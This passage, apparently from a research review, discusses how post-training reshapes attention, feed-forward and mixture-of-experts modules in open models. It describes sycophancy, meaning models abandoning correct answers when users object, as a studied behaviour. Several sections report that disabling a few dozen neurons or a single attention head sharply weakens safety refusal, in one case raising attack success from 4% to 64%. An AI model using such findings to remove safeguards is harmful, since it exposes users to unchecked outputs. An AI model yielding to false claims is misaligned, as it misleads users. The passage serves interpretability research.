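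One study of 13 models found three patterns. Qwen concentrates refusal in a small set of feed-forward neurons, Llama spreads it across skip connections, and some Gemma models show no effect when researchers disable the chosen neurons. Across the 13 models, the ratio predicted how much disabling neurons affected refusal ($R^2 = 0.81$).

The individual results for six models are less consistent. The table shows how much the refusal gap fell after disabling 50 neurons, chosen either by perturbation probing or by the most effective of three gradient methods.

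| Model | FFN/Skip | Perturbation probing | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% | 43% |

In these six models, the ratio explains only about 11% of the variation in the perturbation-probing results. Qwen2.5-14B has the lowest ratio but one of the largest effects. Liu and colleagues explain that the ratio also includes signals that attention passes on from earlier neurons, so it doesn't measure feed-forward activity alone. They report that a version limited to feed-forward output predicted the effects less well ($R^2 = 0.52$).

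The difference between Qwen and Llama partly depends on how researchers choose the neurons. With the better method for each model, the effect is 43% to 49% in the two Llama models, 61% to 64% in the three larger Qwen models, and 32% in the smallest Qwen model.

Results also vary among Gemma models. Disabling the chosen neurons had no effect in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma 4 but reduced the gap by 39% in Gemma-3-4B. Liu and colleagues attribute the Gemma 2 result to an extra normalisation step after each module. But they also say that Gemma models generally have this step, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma 3 differs.

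A zero effect could also mean that the method picked the wrong neurons. The extra normalisation changes how much a neuron affects the output, and the method selects irrelevant neurons in early layers unless this is corrected for. Feed-forward neurons influence some behaviour in Gemma-2-9B: disabling 200 of them cut the equivalent gap for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) by 58%. Weng and colleagues also found that most of attention's effect on refusal in Gemma-4-12B passed through later feed-forward modules. Refusal in Gemma therefore probably passes through feed-forward layers, but not through a set of 50 neurons that this method can find.

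Disabling attention heads can lead to a different conclusion about the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025), in which disabling one head in a Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

The results also vary by behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, disabling the chosen neurons changed only two of the eight behaviours tested, refusal and sycophancy. It did not change language choice, factual recall, arithmetic, step-by-step reasoning, tool use or code generation, so there is little reason to expect one pattern for all of post-training.

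Liu and colleagues propose that control becomes concentrated in feed-forward neurons when post-training opposes a habit of the base model, such as complying with every request.

One study tested sycophancy in nine models. Disabling 200 neurons cut the gap by 81% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 5% in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B the gap fell by 30%, yet the model still corrected all 16 false claims, so a smaller gap doesn't always change the model's answer.

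Liu and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters more than size, because the ratio varies between generations of Qwen. The ratio is 0.57 for Qwen3-4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size. But the largest difference is within one generation, between Qwen2.5-7B (1.06) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.23). If those two models had similar training, size must matter too.

### Changed weights in Qwen2.5-7B

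Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the refusal neurons unchanged and changes attention so that it sends refusal signals through them. To test this, they compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version. Every change above their threshold was in attention's query, key, value and output matrices, and none overlapped with the 50 refusal neurons.

The second result adds nothing to the first, because if all the changes above the threshold are in attention, none can be in feed-forward neurons, whichever 50 the researchers choose.

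The first result depends on the threshold, which Liu and colleagues call the "salience floor" but do not quantify. A high threshold can hide most of an update. As an invented example, suppose that weight changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 in attention and 0.0003 in feed-forward, and that the threshold is 0.002.

| Module | Weights | Expected number above threshold | Share of update energy |
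|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.8 billion | About 470 | 20% |
| Feed-forward | 5.7 billion | Fewer than 1 | 80% |

All the visible changes would then be in attention, although feed-forward weights moved three quarters as far as attention weights on average and made up most of the update energy.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5-7B's feed-forward weights stayed the same. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, which covers Qwen2.5 models, found that every tensor changed in every configuration. In Llama pairs, Sun and colleagues found larger relative changes in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices. Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights may still have changed more than its feed-forward weights, as MedGemma's attention weights did per weight, but the comparison can't show that only attention changed.

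The proposed mechanism could still be right. A late neuron can contribute more to refusal after tuning because its input changed, as in the "Answer in French" example. That change could come from attention weights, earlier feed-forward weights or both. Copying only the tuned attention weights into the base model and measuring the refusal gap would test the claim directly.

### Adapters in small hybrid models

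Hybrid models add a third kind of module to the comparison by replacing some attention with recurrent modules, which carry information along the text in a running state. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested adapters in two such models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers, arranged in sequence. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs an attention module and a recurrent module side by side in each of its 36 blocks and adds their outputs.

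Attention holds 4.4% of the weights in the Qwen model and 6.4% in the Falcon model, while the feed-forward modules hold 26.2% and 43.4%. The models were fine-tuned with rank-16 adapters on 2,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and tested on other GSM8K problems.

| Adapters on | Qwen: weights trained (millions) | Qwen: accuracy | Falcon: weights trained (millions) | Falcon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
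| Nothing | – | 29.7% | – | 38.3% |
| Attention | 1.1 | 39.8% | 2.2 | 55.5% |
| Feed-forward | 5.3 | 38.3% | 5.3 | 50.8% |
| Recurrent | 4.4 | 14.8% | 2.5 | 46.9% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 6.4 | 14.8% | 7.5 | 49.2% |
| Recurrent and feed-forward | 9.7 | 20.3% | 7.8 | 50.8% |
| All three | 10.8 | 37.5% | 11.5 | 50.4% |

Adapters worked best on attention in both models, even though attention had the fewest trainable weights. Thinking Machines Lab found the opposite. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a module's share of the weights determines how well it learns.

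The evidence is thin, though. The tests had 128 to 256 questions, so attention's lead over feed-forward in Qwen amounts to two to four questions. Borobia and colleagues ran each condition once and used the same learning rate for all of them, whereas Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate in each condition. A rate that suits a small adapter may be too high for a larger set of weights.

In Qwen, attention adapters and feed-forward adapters each raised accuracy by about 9 or 10 points, but using both lowered it by 15. An unsuitable learning rate might also explain this result. Borobia and colleagues suggest instead that the two modules learned incompatible changes while the recurrent layers stayed frozen. They note that the combination also did badly on GSM8K after training on code or general conversation. But those runs used the same learning rate, and every adapter placement in Qwen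 scored below the untrained model.

Training the recurrent modules affected the two models most differently, halving Qwen's accuracy but improving Falcon's by 8.6 points. In Qwen, a changed recurrent layer alters the input to every later attention layer, while in Falcon the two modules in a block receive the same input. Borobia and colleagues consider this arrangement the main cause. The experiment can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models, because it included only one model of each type and they came from different developers.

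### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which experts process each token. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_e p_e(x)\,E_e(x),$$

where $E_e$ is expert $e$ and $p_e(x)$ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. Post-training can therefore change the output by altering the experts or by sending tokens to different ones.

Ordinary supervised tuning of mixture-of-experts models changes both routing and the experts' outputs to some extent. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that it clearly shifted which experts received tokens. The paper's method, ExpertCondenser, left routing almost unchanged and altered the experts' outputs more. It also preserved more of the base model's maths ability after training on instructions without maths, so rerouting isn't necessary for learning and may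 do some harm.

Router and expert weights also tend to change together. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) derives this from the gradients. When a token with vector $x$ goes to an expert, the router's vector for that expert and the expert's input weights are both updated along $x$. Experts that don't process the token get no update from it. Copying tuned experts into a base model without the tuned router could therefore separate changes that depend on each other.

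Changing the router can alter attention even when the attention weights are frozen. Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Aware Routing*, gave routers extra information about recent attention patterns and trained only the routing weights. The new routing strengthened attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content) in the next layer.

The results on adapter placement mostly favour the experts. Thinking Machines Lab found the same advantage for feed-forward adapters in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base as in Llama. *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared attention adapters with small trainable modules placed beside the experts. In OLMoE-1B-7B, with about 0.3 million trainable weights active per token, the average score on 14 reasoning tests was 43.4 with attention adapters and 51.6 with the new modules. In Mixtral-8x7B,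 the scores were 82.8 and 85.4, but the new modules had about 30% more active weights.

Two other differences confound this comparison of attention with feed-forward. The attention adapters covered only the query and value matrices, and the best new modules usually had their own trainable router. Versions without routing did worse, so part of the gain comes from the modules' design rather than their location.

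Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed individual neurons through post-training in OLMoE and Instella. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

$$I_j = \|d_j\|\sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_e(x_t)\,a_j(x_t)\right)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of a text and $e$ is the neuron's expert. They then ranked the neurons in each layer and compared the rankings before and after each stage. A correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same.

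Supervised tuning changed the order most, with a median correlation of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. In later stages, the medians were above 0.997. The small changes that preference tuning made in Instella also had little consistent direction across sets of texts.

Preference tuning may have changed behaviour substantially even though the ranking stayed this stable. In Yang and colleagues' study, DPO halved Llama's toxicity with activation shifts that averaged under 1%, which would hardly alter a ranking.

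### Findings by family

The table covers the main claims about attention and feed-forward modules. "Replicated" means the result had the same direction in at least two model families, even if its size varied.

| Finding | Source | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training changes every tensor | *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure* | Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma | Replicated |
| Tuning reuses the base model's attention heads | Pandere and colleagues | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Replicated |
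| Early heads link more instruction verbs | Wu and colleagues | LLaMA, Mistral | Replicated, but weak evidence |
| Feed-forward concepts shift towards user tasks | Wu and colleagues | LLaMA, Mistral | Mixed |
| Feed-forward modules write more refusal after tuning | Weng and colleagues | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Replicated |
| Disabling 50 neurons sharply reduces the refusal gap | Liu, Li and Wu | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Mixed |
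| Feed-forward adapters learn more than attention adapters | Thinking Machines Lab, Borobia and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Falcon | Mixed |
| Early neurons, middle heads and later neurons act in sequence | Sun and colleagues | Llama | One family only |
| Training attention's output matrices teaches much of reasoning | Shao and Wu | Qwen | One family only |
| The largest weight changes are all in attention | Liu, Li and Wu | Qwen2.5-7B | One family only |

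### What differs between released models

When two families give different results, architecture is only one possible reason. Developers also use different data, training methods and numbers of training stages. For example, Vicuna had only supervised training, while Tulu 3 also had DPO and reinforcement learning. Comparing one released pair from each family can't separate these influences.

Models in the same family can have different architectures. Qwen3-4B uses ordinary attention in every layer, while Qwen3.5-0.8B is a hybrid that uses it in only some. Llama models differ in whether attention heads share key and value weights.

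Runwal and colleagues removed some of these differences by applying one recipe to seven base models with 3 to 24 billion weights, from four families that included ordinary transformers and hybrids. In the three models whose internal activations they compared, reinforcement learning left the pattern of similarities between inputs almost unchanged, with a similarity score above 0.998, where 1 means identical. The effects of mid-training varied between models.

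Base models also differ in the skills they have before post-training. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments on maths because the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had already made those models better at maths. A skill that one family gains during post-training may therefore already be present in another family's base model, so comparing the second family's base and tuned weights would not reveal it.

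Most of the models are also small. The hybrids have fewer than 1 billion weights, and the models in the refusal table have 2 to 14 billion, while Thinking Machines Lab puts today's leading models at more than a trillion. Behaviours may be more concentrated in small models than in large ones. When a user objected, Qwen3.5-2B abandoned correct answers on 36.7% of 30 questions, and disabling 20 neurons reduced that rate to zero. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60% to 16.7%. The two models differ in generation as well as size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.
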